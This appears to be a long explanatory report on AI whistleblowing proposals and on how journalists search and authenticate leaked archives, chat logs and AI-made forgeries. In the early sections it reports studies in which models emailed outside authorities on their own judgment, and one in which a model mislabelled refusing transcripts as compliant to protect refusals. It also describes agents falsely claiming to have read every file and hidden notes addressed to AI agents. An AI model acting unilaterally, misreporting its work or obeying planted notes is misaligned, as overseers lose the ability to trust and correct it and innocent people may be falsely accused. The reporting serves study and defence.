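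In an interview for The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *'This is AI out of control'* (2026), the lead researcher, Aengus Lynch, asked, "Who is accountable for what Claude just did?" A human whistleblower can be questioned in court about what they saw and why they acted. Jenny could be questioned too, but much of what persuaded her came from the model. Maury Shenk, who runs an AI alignment company, told the Bureau that researchers can set up such scenarios to get a particular outcome, and that the scenarios don't reliably predict what a model would do in a real workplace.

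### The case for machine whistleblowing

Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Whistleblowing and the machine*, argue that AI agents sometimes have a duty to report severe wrongdoing by the organisations that make or deploy them. They oppose what they call "random snitching", in which a model emails whichever authority or newspaper it picks. Under their proposal, a report is protected only if the agent had access to the information through its role, alleges serious wrongdoing, makes a claim that fits the reliable evidence, and uses an approved channel.

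An agent's report would normally go to the organisation's own compliance office. If that office failed to act within set limits, the report would go to an independent auditor and ultimately to a regulator. In urgent cases the agent could skip the compliance office. Investigators would know the agent by a pseudonym, and only designated people could look up its identity. A disclosure through any other channel would count as a breach of secrecy and could bring a penalty.

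Reporting by AI systems would be most useful where they have replaced the staff. An AI accountant might see every hidden payment in a company, while no human employee sees more than a few. Anthropic accepted in its Petri article that such reporting could, in principle, help to prevent some large-scale harms.

However, the accused organisation would have to build the system. Slavkovik and colleagues acknowledge that companies have reasons not to, including the cost, the loss of their information advantage and the risk that attackers would exploit the reporting channel. A leader who had replaced the staff would probably control the compliance office too, so the proposal would need a law requiring it and a regulator whom the leader could not dismiss. The proposal also leaves out abuse by an individual user, such as the division head. The researchers treat reporting such abuse as an exception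 to confidentiality, like a doctor's right to break a patient's confidence when lives are at risk.

### The case against it

False accusations are the most immediate problem, because a model may see only three emails from a dispute that has lasted for years. Suppose an AI assistant handles a million conversations, of which 100 involve serious abuse. If it wrongly reported one innocent conversation in a thousand, it would make about 1,000 false accusations and at most 100 true ones, and regulators would soon stop reading its reports.

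Anyone who can put a file where an AI agent will read it could fake evidence of wrongdoing. A rival could plant a forged memo in a company's shared folder and wait for the agent to alert the authorities. A reporter who received the memo would phone people and look for other copies, but an agent often has only the files in front of it. The experiments are an example, because the researchers invented every document that the models reported.

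The strongest objection to having AI systems report wrongdoing concerns who would receive the reports. In Xinjiang, officials treated daily prayer as a reason for suspicion, and AI systems told to report wrongdoing there would report people for praying. Even in a democracy, an AI system that reported broken rules might report leakers. A nurse who copies false bills for a newspaper may be breaking the hospital's confidentiality rules, and the hospital's AI system could detect the copying. If AI systems in every office reported such violations, leaking would be harder.

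Users would also stop confiding in AI systems that might report them. This would especially hurt potential whistleblowers, since an employee who suspects a manager might well ask a chatbot what to do before talking to a lawyer.

AI developers have mostly sided with the critics for now. In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models, which describes how it wants them to behave and is used in their training. In it, Anthropic accepts that a model could, in principle, be right to report severe misconduct to outsiders once other options have failed. But it tells Claude to rule out unauthorised whistleblowing for the time being, because Claude's judgment is not yet good enough, mistakes would be serious and society has not prepared for it. Anthropic also gives much the same warning as Forethought, noting that illegitimate seizures of power have needed many people's cooperation.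 It wants Claude to refuse to help with them, as some of those people might have done.

Lynch and colleagues found Claude's constitution ambiguous about their leak scenario. Under the constitution, Claude should be a "conscientious objector" to illegitimate uses of power, which include hiding important risks from the public. But when Claude sees reason to deviate from instructions, it should choose the most cautious action available, such as raising concerns or declining to continue. OpenAI's similar document, the Model Spec, is more direct and forbids the company's models to act as "an enforcer of laws or morality".

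Those restrictions seem right for current models, because some of them readily reported harmless acts. But they mean that if a leader replaced the staff with Claude, Claude might refuse an illegal order without telling anyone outside.

### Refuse, tell a person, or keep a log

A mistaken report can ruin a career, which is much worse than the small delay a mistaken refusal usually causes. Refusal also directly addresses Forethought's main concern, because a leader whose AI systems refuse illegal orders needs human help again. Forethought wants developers to write such refusals into their rules, and governments to require them in contracts.

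But a user can get around a refusal. The founder in the fraud scenario could have switched from Claude Sonnet 4.6 to DeepSeek V4. A user can also divide the abuse into small steps. In one run, GPT-5.5 sent investors a figure that the company's lawyer had not approved and removed the founder's payment from a spreadsheet. It refused only when he asked it to rewrite the board minutes to imply that the board had approved the payment. Some requests look harmless, as the division head's request to the tax agency's system did. And a refusal alone alerts only the person who made the request.

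Alternatively, the system could tell a named person. Guey, Jahangir and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Finds Hidden Messages, Does It Report?*, tested how often four models would tell their users about a note addressed to another AI system. The models came across the note while doing simple jobs, such as checking an invoice. In the harmful versions, the note might tell the other system to approve the invoice without permission and conceal it. Without an instruction to report such notes, the models told the user about a message for another AI in 16 of 128 sessions, all with Claude Sonnet 4.6. With the added line "Tell me if you encounter messages addressed to other AI agents", they did so in 127 of 128.

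The models did worse when the researchers disguised the note with a cipher that moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet. With the note disguised, the instruction raised reports from none to 70 out of 128. Some models failed to decode the note, and the provider's filters stopped many of Claude's sessions.

One sentence in a prompt can therefore make a model much more useful as a witness. But the abuser may be the one writing the prompt, and would leave the sentence out or tell the model to keep quiet. The duty to notify would have to come from the developer's training or from the law, and the model would have to notify someone outside the user's chain of command. For the tax agency, that might be an ombudsman. In the fictional AI company, Claude Opus 4.5 first took its concern to the leaders who had approved the misleading result, and they dismissed it.

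The software logs what the agent did without accusing anyone, and several institutions hold the keys to the log, as with the shared key described earlier. A mistake is less likely to harm an innocent person, because a human investigator looks at the evidence before anyone names a suspect. But someone has to check the log, and a large agency's AI systems might produce millions of entries a day. The institutions would probably need other AI systems to pick out the suspicious ones.

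Lynch and colleagues found a problem with using AI in that role when they asked models to label transcripts in which another model had refused an order, such as one to help with mass surveillance. When the prompt said that developers would use the labels to train future models not to refuse, Claude Mythos Preview wrongly labelled the refusing model as compliant in 86 per cent of cases. The rate fell to 4 per cent when the prompt let the model decline to label. Investigators should therefore be able to read the original log, and an AI reviewer should be able to record that it declined to judge an entry.

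For the tax agency, the best arrangement would combine these options. The model would decline to rank people once it had evidence that they were selected for political reasons, notify the ombudsman and leave the list in a log that a court could open. If the model missed the evidence, as it easily might, the log would still contain the list. The agency's leaders could dismantle these safeguards if they also controlled the ombudsman and the courts. Forethought therefore wants safeguards in place before AI can meaningfully help with a coup, while leaders still depend on people who might object to the safeguards being removed.

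## How do reporters read and authenticate a leaked archive?

Insiders often hand over far more than anyone can read. A reporter has to find the few pages that matter and then authenticate them by confirming that each record is what it appears to be. AI has made the reading much faster since the Panama Papers, but authentication still depends mostly on old records and phone calls.

### Searching three million pages

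In the biggest recent test, the US Justice Department lawfully published about three million pages of records on Jeffrey Epstein, the financier who died in jail in 2019 while awaiting trial for sex trafficking. Reporters did not have to prove that the files, released on 30 January 2026, came from the government, but they had to search them much as they would search a leak.

Reporters first use text recognition to make the files searchable, as they did for the Panama Papers. Mistakes at this stage are easy to overlook, because a search for a name will miss a garbled page without any warning. 404 Media's *Data Hoarder Uses AI to Create Searchable Database of Epstein Files* describes a volunteer who used AI to transcribe thousands of pages about Epstein and index the people and places in them. Some of the transcripts came out as gibberish. Newer software isn't always better. GIJN's *Tips for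 Using AI as a Reporting Tool to Uncover Wrongdoing* recounts how the Californian newsroom CalMatters tried generative AI on disclosure forms, could not get reliable data, and went back to a simple free program built by a journalist.

Keyword search works best for people who already know what they are looking for. Ravin Sampat of the BBC told the Reuters Institute that its reporters avoided common words such as "investment" and searched for rarer ones. One of the BBC's main stories came from a listener who searched for initials, shortened names and places. She found an email in which Andrew Mountbatten-Windsor, the former prince, appeared to share confidential documents with Epstein while serving as a British trade envoy. Police arrested him in February on suspicion of misconduct in public office.

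*Epstein Files Engine* (Nguyen, Freedman and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that *The New York Times* built for reporters who start with only a hunch. A reporter might ask what unpublished information the files contain about a person. A language model turns the question into database queries and runs them on the files, the newspaper's archive and a list of other outlets' headlines. It then writes a report that cites the documents it found. By mid-June more than 100 journalists had asked 4,500 questions, and at least 20 published stories had drawn on the reports. The *Times* told its staff not to trust the tool's statistics, to treat its reports as fallible, and to check every finding against the cited document.

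The tool also had to recognise pages that the government had released more than once. It compared the text and the appearance of each pair of pages and combined the two similarities:

score = (text similarity + visual similarity + 1) / 3

The method scored each pair of pages on text and visual similarity and counted a score of 0.92 or more as a duplicate, so two pages with identical text also needed a visual similarity of at least 0.76. When Nguyen and colleagues later checked 400 pairs by hand, they estimated that the method found 86 per cent of true duplicates, but that only 28 per cent of the pairs it flagged were duplicates. A search for new material that left out flagged pages might therefore miss something nobody had seen. Some of the false matches were copies of the same page with different words blacked out, which a reporter would want to compare.

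### Small error rates, many errors

A language model can misrepresent the documents it summarises without inventing anything. In *Not Wrong, But Untrue* (2025), Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's NotebookLM about up to 300 documents on the legal fight over TikTok. Twelve of the 40 answers contained at least one unsupported statement. The rate was 40 per cent for both ChatGPT and Gemini, and 13 per cent for NotebookLM, which cites its sources. Most of the errors were overinterpretations, such as presenting a senator's opinion at a hearing as a fact about TikTok.

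That kind of error is particularly dangerous in a leak. If a manager writes in an email that a colleague took bribes, and the summary drops the words "according to the manager", the newspaper may publish a libel.

The sample was small and the models date from mid-2025. Newer models make fewer mistakes, but a long report gives them many chances to make one. For *LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation*, Luo, Gong and colleagues (2026) had four recent AI agents write 1,440 investment memos and checked 77,272 claims in them against official filings. Fewer than 2 per cent of the claims contradicted the filings, but 37 to 41 per cent of the memos contained at least one that did. The memos averaged about 54 claims each, so if errors fell at random, an error rate of 1.5 per cent would leave at least one error in about 56 per cent of them (1 − 0.985^54). The real share was lower because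 errors tended to cluster in the same memos. An editor who received ten of these memos would expect about four to contain at least one such error.

If a reporter asks an agent to read a whole folder, the agent may skip some of the files. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models sets of files to review, each set small enough for the model to take in at once. The agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9 per cent of 1,140 runs, even though a file counted as opened if the agent had seen a single distinctive line of it. In 80.4 per cent of the incomplete runs, the agent either claimed to have read everything or didn't mention the unopened files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened every file.

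Reporters should be most skeptical when an AI agent says the files contain nothing about a minister, because it may not have opened every file. That is fairly simple to check, since the agent's software records which files it opened and an ordinary program can compare that list with the folder.

### Keeping the files in the building

Sending a leak to an outside AI service creates another copy that the newsroom does not control. The provider may keep the text for weeks, or longer if a court orders it to. Prosecutors looking for a source could demand the files from the provider instead of the newspaper. The *Times* searched the Epstein files with Google's database service, which was reasonable for public records but would be a serious risk with secret documents leaked by an engineer.

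Reporters can instead run a smaller model on the newsroom's own computer. In *On-Premise AI for the Newsroom*, Hagar, Diakopoulos and Gilbert (2025) tested this on a laptop with 24 gigabytes of memory. One of their collections held 292 legal and business documents about Donald Trump's golf course in Scotland. Each claim in the resulting reports had a code linking it to a passage in the files, and a typical run took two to three hours.

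The best model, Qwen 3 14B, made the equivalent of one or two minor errors per report. GPT-OSS 20B did nearly as well with material about the golf course but much worse with articles about AI and the environment, where it cited documents it had not found in the search, probably because its training data covered that subject. A small model may therefore work better on an obscure secret archive than on a famous scandal. The system could not correct its own mistakes, and Qwen added two severe errors when it merged its partial reports on the golf course into a final one.

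### Where the files came from

To authenticate a leaked archive, reporters usually check the source first, then the files themselves, then outside records. They approach the accused last because an organisation that learns of a leak can destroy evidence or trace the source, as the NSA traced Reality Winner.

Questions about the source concern a record's *provenance*, meaning who made it and who has held it since. A reporter asks whether the source's job gave them access, how they copied the files, and who else has had the files since. If the source has a political motive, the reporter has reason to look harder for changes to the files.

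The laptop of Hunter Biden, son of former president Joe Biden, shows why it matters who has handled a leaked archive. According to store records, he left it at a repair shop in April 2019. The *New York Post* published material from it in October 2020, shortly before his father won the presidential election. Republicans saw the material as proof that Hunter's business deals had enriched his father, while Democrats suspected manipulation and possibly Russian involvement. *The Washington Post* got a copy in 2021 from a political researcher who had once worked for Steve Bannon, an adviser to Donald Trump.

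Investigators who examined another copy for CBS News found no sign of tampering and no new files after April 2019. Some copies that circulated later appeared to contain data added after that date. Copies of a genuine laptop's data can be sound or doubtful, so a newsroom has to authenticate the one it holds.

Reporters next check whether the archive is internally consistent. Replies should fit the emails they answer, and an official should not use a job title before being promoted to it. If the adviser in the tax agency example refers to 400 names, the attachment should contain 400. Forging one page is easy, but a forger who invents ten years of correspondence has to keep thousands of such details consistent.

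Reporters then look at the metadata, the information a computer stores about a file, such as when and on which device it was created. Metadata can expose a careless forger, but it is easy to change, and ordinary copying can damage it. Matt Green and Jake Williams, the security experts who examined the *Washington Post*'s copy, found no clear evidence of tampering but could not rule it out, because careless handling of the drive had made some of the files they needed unusable.

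The Washington Examiner's *Hunter Biden’s laptop is 100% authentic, forensic examination concludes* reported that another examiner, Gus Dimitrelos, reached a much firmer conclusion. He cited thousands of Biden's photographs and hundreds of identifiers that showed Biden was the laptop's only user. This is good evidence that the laptop was Biden's, but it can't rule out that someone later added a document to a particular copy.

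### Matching the files with the outside world

Records that the source could not have altered are usually the best evidence. The Washington Post's *2 experts used email headers to determine veracity* (2022) says the newspaper asked whether the experts could verify an email mathematically and whether outside information confirmed it. Swedish government records matched emails about office space that Biden had rented. Bank documents Senate investigators had obtained matched some of the financial material, and other recipients confirmed emails they had received. Reporters working on the Epstein files likewise check meetings mentioned in emails against flight logs.

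Some outside records belong to companies that can withdraw them. According to CNTI, Planet Labs restricted its satellite images during the 2026 war with Iran at the request of the US government, which cited operational security. Reporters trying to check a leaked target list against the damage on the ground would have lost one of their main ways to do it.

The last step is to ask the accused about the material. They may confirm it, as Meta did with its chatbot rules, or point out an error that nobody else could have noticed. Fairness also requires this step. A refusal to comment or a failure to object is not confirmation.

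### How a mail server signs an email

Many emails carry a digital signature that can help reporters authenticate them. Under a standard called DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM), the sender's mail server attaches the signature so that other servers can recognise forged mail. If the finance ministry uses DKIM and the adviser emails the list of 400 names to the tax agency, that email will carry a signature.

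1. The ministry's technicians have already created a secret key, which stays on the mail server, and a public key, which they put in the internet's public directory under the ministry's domain name.
2. When the adviser presses "send", the server computes a hash of the message body, including the attached list.
3. The server writes this hash into a new line in the email's header, the part that most readers never see. It adds the ministry's domain name and the names of the other header lines it will sign, such as the sender, date and subject.
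4. It hashes those header lines together with the new one, signs the result with the secret key, and adds the signature.
5. The tax agency's server looks up the public key, recomputes both hashes and checks that the signature fits.

A reporter with the original file can repeat the signature check years later. If somebody has removed even one name from the list, the email's body will produce a different hash and the check will fail. The reporter needs the raw email, because a printout or screenshot lacks the exact text that the server signed. The check also requires the public key from that time, which may be unavailable if the ministry has since replaced it and nobody saved the old one.

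Green and Williams verified nearly 22,000 of the roughly 129,000 emails on the drive this way. Those emails came from the accounts named in them, and nobody had altered the signed content. A valid signature does not show who sent the email, since a thief with the password could send a signed one. It also does not show that the archive is complete. A hostile source could leak a hundred genuine emails and leave out the reply that explains them.

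The other 107,000 emails were unproven but not necessarily fake, because a server may never have signed them. Servers add the signature as a message goes out, so the copy in the sender's "sent" folder often lacks one. Messages between colleagues may also lack one if they never leave the organisation, which can make leaks about internal abuse harder to authenticate.

A failed signature is more suspicious than a missing one, though the cause can be innocent, such as a mailing list that added a footer or an export program that changed the line breaks. If fifty emails from one account pass and the only incriminating one fails, a reporter should not publish it without other evidence.

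Signatures also let people who steal private correspondence, such as blackmailers, prove that it is real, although the standard's designers only wanted to stop forged mail. In 2020 Green urged Google to replace its keys regularly and publish the old secret ones. Anyone could then forge old signatures, so they would no longer prove that a stolen email from years ago was real, while new mail would still be protected from forgery.

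The proposal would protect many private people, but it would also let an official disown a genuine email. A newsroom could reduce this problem by registering a hash of the archive with an outside time-stamping service on the day the archive arrives. The signatures would then remain useful as evidence for any email whose key was still secret that day. If the source waited several years before leaking, that proof would be lost.

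### False pages in real archives

Checking a sample, as ICIJ did when it compared two sets of Mossack Fonseca documents, can establish that an archive is broadly genuine, but it will probably miss false pages if there are only a few. If someone has altered five documents out of 10,000, a random sample of 100 has only about a 5 per cent chance of including any of them.

*Tainted Leaks* (2017), by Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, documents the technique of including altered documents in a leak. In October 2016 the journalist David Satter, a critic of the Russian government, typed his password into a fake Google page. Hackers stole his emails, and about two weeks later a pro-Russian group called CyberBerkut published some of them. Several documents showed no sign of changes, but somebody had rewritten Satter's report on an investigative project at Radio Liberty, a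 broadcaster funded by the US government.

The original listed 14 articles, all from Radio Liberty. The altered version listed 24 and left out references to the broadcaster. Most of the added articles were about corruption around Vladimir Putin, and several were by the opposition leader Alexei Navalny. The changes made genuine reporting by independent Russians look like a foreign operation, and Russian state media presented it as a CIA plot. John Scott-Railton, a researcher on the project, called such forgeries "fakes in a forest of facts" in a press release from the Munk School.

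Citizen Lab exposed the changes by obtaining the original from Satter and comparing the two. It did the same with files stolen from the Open Society Foundations, which fund civil society groups. The forgers had added Navalny's foundation to a budget and put a dollar amount in the column for the approval date. In another document, they changed "news site" to "news sites" but left the "an" in front. These mistakes are useful clues, but a more careful forger would not make them.

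CyberBerkut published Satter's report as screenshots, so reporters had no metadata or signature to check. Newsrooms should therefore ask for original files and be wary when a source has only pictures. They also need to authenticate every document they plan to publish, even if the rest of the archive looks genuine. The person named in a document may hold an unaltered copy, which is another reason to contact them before publication.

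### The memos that CBS could not authenticate

On 8 September 2004, two months before a presidential election, CBS broadcast a story about George W. Bush's service in the Texas Air National Guard in the early 1970s. It relied partly on memos attributed to Jerry Killian, Bush's former commander, who had died in 1984. According to the memos, Killian had felt pressure to improve Bush's record.

Within hours, bloggers pointed out that the memos looked as if they had been made on a modern word processor. The letters had proportional spacing, which few office typewriters of the time could produce, and text typed into Microsoft Word with its default settings matched one memo almost exactly. CBS defended the story for nearly two weeks and then admitted that it could not prove the documents genuine.

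The producers made mistakes at almost every step. Their source, the retired Guard officer Bill Burkett, gave them photocopies, which ruled out tests on the ink and paper. He said the memos came from another officer, which he later admitted was a lie, and CBS did not check with that officer before the broadcast. Two of the document examiners CBS consulted raised doubts, and the one it relied on looked mainly at the signature. When CBS showed the memos to the White House on the day of the broadcast, an official did not dispute them, and the producers took that as support.

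An independent panel blamed a "myopic zeal" to be first with the story. CBS dismissed the producer and asked three executives to resign. The panel did not conclude that the memos were forged, but it didn't have to, since a newsroom has to show that its documents are genuine. The failure also damaged the underlying story. Other, authentic records showed gaps in Bush's service, but the public argument had shifted to whether a typewriter of the period could have produced the memos.

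### A chat log that anyone could type

A leaked conversation with an AI system is the hardest item to authenticate because it is usually plain text, and a forger can type both sides in an afternoon. Xing, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *VCT* that a screenshot is easy to fake, that anyone can edit exported text, and that a shared chat link may later display something different. Users can also edit a question or ask for a new answer, so a genuine log may show only the one damaging answer out of ten.

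Courts already use chatbot records. In *United States v. Rinderknecht*, an affidavit cited the defendant's questions to ChatGPT as evidence of intent. Police can seize a phone and a court can demand the company's copy of the chats, but reporters can do neither.

A long chat history is harder to invent than a single page. For one investigation, the *Times* used AI to find themes in more than 3,000 pages of a user's ChatGPT transcripts, according to the Online Journalism Awards' *The New York Times's A.I. Toolkit for Investigative Journalism*. *Times* reporters also gave other chatbots the same scenarios and saw similar behaviour. That result makes a transcript more plausible but does not prove that the conversation took place.

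Sources who leak their own chats can sign in and open the conversation on the reporter's computer, because they could easily alter a web page on their own. Signing in to somebody else's account may be a crime, and an American reporter who does this could lose the protection of the *Bartnicki* ruling.

The most direct solution would be for AI companies to sign conversations, as mail servers sign email. Xing and colleagues propose linking each question and answer in a hash chain, combining all of a user's conversations in a hash tree, and having both the user and the company sign the root. In their prototype, this added 0.9 per cent to the storage for 21 kilobytes of text.

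However, their method for sharing an extract requires a new signature from the account's owner, and the division head at the tax agency would be unlikely to sign an extract for a newspaper. An insider would instead need a copy of the signed root and the hashes that connect the conversation to it. If the company signed each answer as it produced it, a leaker would need only the answer and its signature. But the objection to signed email would then apply here too, because a thief could prove that somebody had asked a chatbot about an illness or an affair.

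### Bills, access logs and repeated answers

Until companies sign conversations, reporters can compare a chat log with records kept for other purposes. Organisations that connect their own software to a model usually pay by the token, a word or piece of a word. The same text always produces the same number of tokens for a given model. If the leaked log of the tax agent's session contains 1,214,306 tokens of input and the agency's usage record shows that number for the same hour, the match is unlikely to be a coincidence. A forger who had seen the usage record could add text until the totals matched, but matching the tax database's access log as well would be much harder.

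Researchers have also tested whether a particular model wrote a particular text. Repeating the prompt proves little, because models usually choose each token partly at random. Even with the random choice switched off, answers can vary because computers round numbers slightly differently depending on the order in which they add them. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test that ran the same prompt 1,000 times in this way and got 80 different answers.

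Their own method uses the fact that a computer's random numbers come from a starting value called a seed. The model gives every possible next token a score, the software adds a random number to each score, and the highest total wins. A checker who knows the seed can recreate the random numbers, and compares two totals at each point in the text:

gap = (total for the token that the checker's copy prefers) − (total for the token in the log)

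Suppose the scores for "audit" and "review" are 5.0 and 4.8, and the random numbers added to them are 0.1 and 0.6. The totals are 5.1 and 5.4, so the model should write "review". If the log has "review", the gap is zero, and if it has "audit", the gap is 0.3. Rounding differences cause an occasional small gap, while text from another source causes many larger ones. With the same seed, more than 98 per cent of the tokens matched exactly. With about 300 tokens, the method could also detect that a provider had used a compressed version of the model.

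To test whether a model wrote a leaked log, a checker needs the model itself, the seed, the settings and the entire prompt, including any system prompt. Outsiders can't get the internals of closed models such as Claude or GPT, so only the company could run the test. Without the seed, a checker can still measure how likely the model was to write the text, but Karvonen and colleagues showed that someone could defeat this simpler test by adjusting how randomly the model chooses its words.

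A cryptographic proof could let someone check a model's answer without having the model. *Sable* (2026) describes a proof that a model with a given fingerprint produced a given answer to a given prompt. The person asking supplies a random number that helps determine the seed, and the proof also covers where the answer stops, so a provider cannot secretly cut it short. Such proofs have been very slow. An earlier system cited in *DiFR* needed about 44 minutes per token for a small model, or roughly 15 days for a 500-token answer. Whoever runs the model also has to produce the proof, and a tax agency that used its own model to single out opponents would have no reason to do so.

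Even a perfect test of whether the model produced a leaked answer would leave open the most important question, which is who wrote the prompt. The evidence of abuse is often in the prompt. A forger could type "rank these opposition donors" into the real model and leak its real answer, which would pass the test. To show that the division head typed the prompt, a reporter would still need the agency's sign-in records or a colleague who saw it happen.

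## How much do AI-made forgeries weaken leaks as evidence?

A reporter who receives a leaked memo or chat log now has to assume that somebody could have faked it in minutes. Henk van Ess, who helps newsrooms fight misinformation, wrote in GIJN's *AI Detection Reporting Guide* that he had invented a political scandal, with news anchors, protest footage and a fictional mayor, in 28 minutes for eight dollars.

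Easily made forgeries can weaken leaks as evidence in three ways. People may believe a false document. They may dismiss a true one as forged, which helps whoever it incriminates. Or newsrooms may not have time to check every document, so genuine ones go unread. The cases from late 2026 suggest that dismissal and overload are the more serious dangers, at least for reporters who check before they publish.

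### A clumsy forgery that ministers vouched for

On 30 November 2026, an account on the blogging site Medium published what it called the transcript of a phone call on 16 October between the French president, Emmanuel Macron, and the British prime minister, Andy Burnham. *What We Know About Alleged Transcript Of Telephone Call* (2026), by the fact-checking site Lead Stories, reproduces the English text, in which the two men agree to keep Ukraine fighting until 2029 and to deprive Russia of Kaliningrad and Crimea. The account had published nothing else, gave no source for the transcript and did not explain why the original was in Japanese.

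The account that posted the alleged Macron-Burnham transcript had 16 followers, according to Meduza's *Russia summoned the French and British ambassadors to its Foreign Ministry* (2026), but pro-Kremlin outlets picked it up on 2 December. The next day the Kremlin accused France and Britain of trying to start a nuclear war, and Russia summoned both ambassadors. The New Indian Express' *Russia summons envoys over Macron-Burnham 'fake' transcript* (2026) reported that the foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said he had "all grounds to believe the transcript is authentic" but offered no evidence. The Kremlin's spokesman then argued that the transcript made it "very problematic" for Europeans to join talks on ending the war, according to ABC News' *Russia summons UK, French ambassadors over Macron-Burnham transcript branded fake* (2026).

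Macron's office called the document a crude forgery. Downing Street said the two leaders did not speak that day and that it publishes summaries of all the prime minister's calls with other leaders. Meduza's *France and Britain say Russia’s fake transcript of a call* (2026) reported that the governments described the affair in a joint statement as "a new low for the Kremlin".

These denials alone do not settle the matter, because both governments would also deny a real conversation of this kind, and a missing summary does not prove that there was no call. The language is better evidence. Takashi Hirano, a Japanese journalist who works in Ukraine, found that the Japanese version mixed two styles of numeral in one line, spelled a common word in phonetic script where a Japanese writer would use characters, and dropped a letter as learners do. InternetUA's *Очевидний фейк* (2026) reported Hirano's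 view that somebody with poor Japanese had translated the text from Russian.

Nobody has established who wrote the transcript. Unnamed sources close to the Kremlin told Meduza that it came from the Social Design Agency, a team of political strategists that works with Russia's presidential administration. Nobody has shown that AI was involved either, and Hirano thinks translation software would not make some of the mistakes. So the most consequential forged leak of the season may have been a poor forgery made by hand. Its quality hardly mattered, because the officials who vouched for it had their own reasons to do so.

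Lead Stories needed much less time to expose a fake photograph that appeared on X on 2 September. It showed Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, with Jeffrey Epstein, above a case number and a document number. Lead Stories' *FAKE Photo Shows Ursula von der Leyen With Jeffrey Epstein* (2026) reports that OpenAI's checking tool found an invisible mark that the company's image generator adds to pictures. The fact-checkers also searched the Epstein files on the Justice Department's website and found neither number.

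Searching for the numbers was the more useful test because it would have exposed the picture no matter what software had made it. But it worked only because the government had put the real files online. If the forger had attributed the picture to a secret police archive, outsiders could not have looked up the numbers.

### A real memo that fact-checkers called fake

In mid-November 2026, an image of an internal notice spread on social media. It appeared to come from the Chicago office of Homeland Security Investigations, a division of ICE, and warned staff that a software update made their iPhones record nearby conversations and send transcripts to Apple for advertising.

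On 18 November, Lead Stories' *FAKE AI-Generated Image Shows Homeland Security Investigations Memo* (2026) reported that the notice was not authentic. Four detection tools had rated the image as very likely AI-generated. One put the likelihood at 98 per cent, and another found signs that somebody had made or edited it with OpenAI's software. Lead Stories had asked the Department of Homeland Security for comment but published before receiving an answer.

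The notice was real. Hurowitz, Mazurov and Loftus (2026) reported a day later, in *ICE Spreads Misinformation About Securing Your iPhone*, that an ICE spokesperson had verified it. Staff in at least three regional offices also told them about memos with almost the same wording. The spokesperson admitted that the notice "was not accurate and was subsequently corrected". The iPhone feature it described, Live Listen, helps people with hearing difficulties, and users must switch it on themselves.

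Tech Times UK's *ICE Reportedly Warned Its Own Staff That Apple Was Spying on Them* (2026) pointed out that the two accounts were hard to reconcile. The fact-checking site Snopes largely resolved the conflict in an article reprinted by La Vie Zine as *Did Chicago HSI send inaccurate warning about Apple's 'Live Listen' feature?* (2026). Snopes traced the image back to a Facebook post of 15 November, whose version had the same wording but wider borders, more detail at the bottom and no visible trace of AI. Somebody had presumably used an AI tool to tidy up the screenshot, though nobody knows who or why.

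The detectors were therefore probably right about the picture. The fact-checkers were wrong to treat the use of AI on an image as proof that the agency had not sent the message. Using four detectors added little because they all examined the same altered copy. Calling one of the regional offices would have been more useful than running all four.

ICE could confirm the notice with little harm to itself, because the notice was only embarrassing. An agency that had profiled journalists would have strong reason to keep quiet if a genuine leak were mistakenly judged fake. It could also release retouched copies of the leak and wait for fact-checkers to discredit them. In the Chicago case, the retouched copy spread more widely than the unaltered one, apparently without anyone planning it.

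### What officials gain by crying "fake"

The law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron coined the term *liar's dividend* for the benefit a guilty person gains by calling real evidence fake when people know that fakes are common. The guilty person doesn't have to prove anything. In *Holding the Line*, a Princeton University report on a June workshop of journalists, researchers and technologists, Schellmann, Hwang and colleagues (2026) observe that dismissing evidence this way now takes almost no effort, while checking it is slow and expensive.

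The best evidence that politicians can benefit from dismissing true stories as fake comes from *The Liar's Dividend*, a paper by the political scientists Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno, published in the *American Political Science Review* in 2024. In its five experiments, more than 15,000 American adults saw stories about real political scandals, followed by replies that the politician might have given. In some replies the politician stressed how hard it had become to know what was true, and in others the politician blamed opponents and called on supporters to rally.

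Both kinds of reply increased support for the politician across party lines and worked better than an apology or silence. They worked against written reports of a scandal but largely failed when people had seen a video of it.

This is bad news for leaks about AI, because nearly all the records that would prove misuse are text, such as a list of names a tax official typed into a model. However, the people in the experiments judged a politician after reading a short story, without a group of newsrooms to confirm the documents or a court to examine them. The experiments measured how a denial affects public support, which would matter much more to a minister than to a judge.

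The result for video is the most likely to be out of date, because Schiff and colleagues gathered their data before people could make convincing video with cheap AI tools. If their participants trusted video because it was hard to fake, that trust should have weakened since. But people may go on believing what they see even when they know about deepfakes, in which case video would keep its advantage. Finding out which is true would require repeating the experiment with people who are used to AI video.

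Courts have so far been harder to persuade that a recording might be fake. In a lawsuit over a fatal Tesla crash, the victim's family wanted to question Elon Musk about recorded statements on the safety of the company's driving software. Tesla's lawyers replied that Musk was a frequent target of deepfakes and could not vouch for the recordings. In 2023 the judge called this argument "deeply troubling" and tentatively ordered Musk to testify. Unlike a newspaper, a judge can make someone who claims a recording is fake answer questions under oath.

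### When the checking outgrows the newsroom

Suppose a newsroom's tip line receives 1,000 documents, of which 100 are genuine and 900 are forged. A detector catches 90 per cent of the forgeries and wrongly rejects 5 per cent of the genuine documents. In this invented example, 95 genuine documents and 90 forgeries pass, so reporters can't trust a document just because a detector that sounds accurate has accepted it.

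If G is the number of genuine documents and F the number of fakes, and if a check passes a fraction g of the genuine ones and f of the fakes, the genuine share of what gets through is:

G × g / (G × g + F × f)

If a detector passes 95 genuine documents and 90 fakes, about 51 per cent of the documents it passes are genuine. If forgers then send ten times as many fakes, the detector passes 900 of them, and the genuine share falls to about 10 per cent even though the detector's error rates have not changed.

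Suppose reporters also check each surviving document against something the forger did not control, such as a second copy or an official database, and that 80 per cent of genuine documents and only 1 per cent of fakes pass this check.

| | 900 fakes | 9,000 fakes |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine documents past the detector | 95 | 95 |
| Fakes past the detector | 90 | 900 |
| Genuine share | 51% | 10% |
| Genuine documents past both checks | 76 | 76 |
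| Fakes past both checks | about 1 | 9 |
| Genuine share | 99% | 89% |
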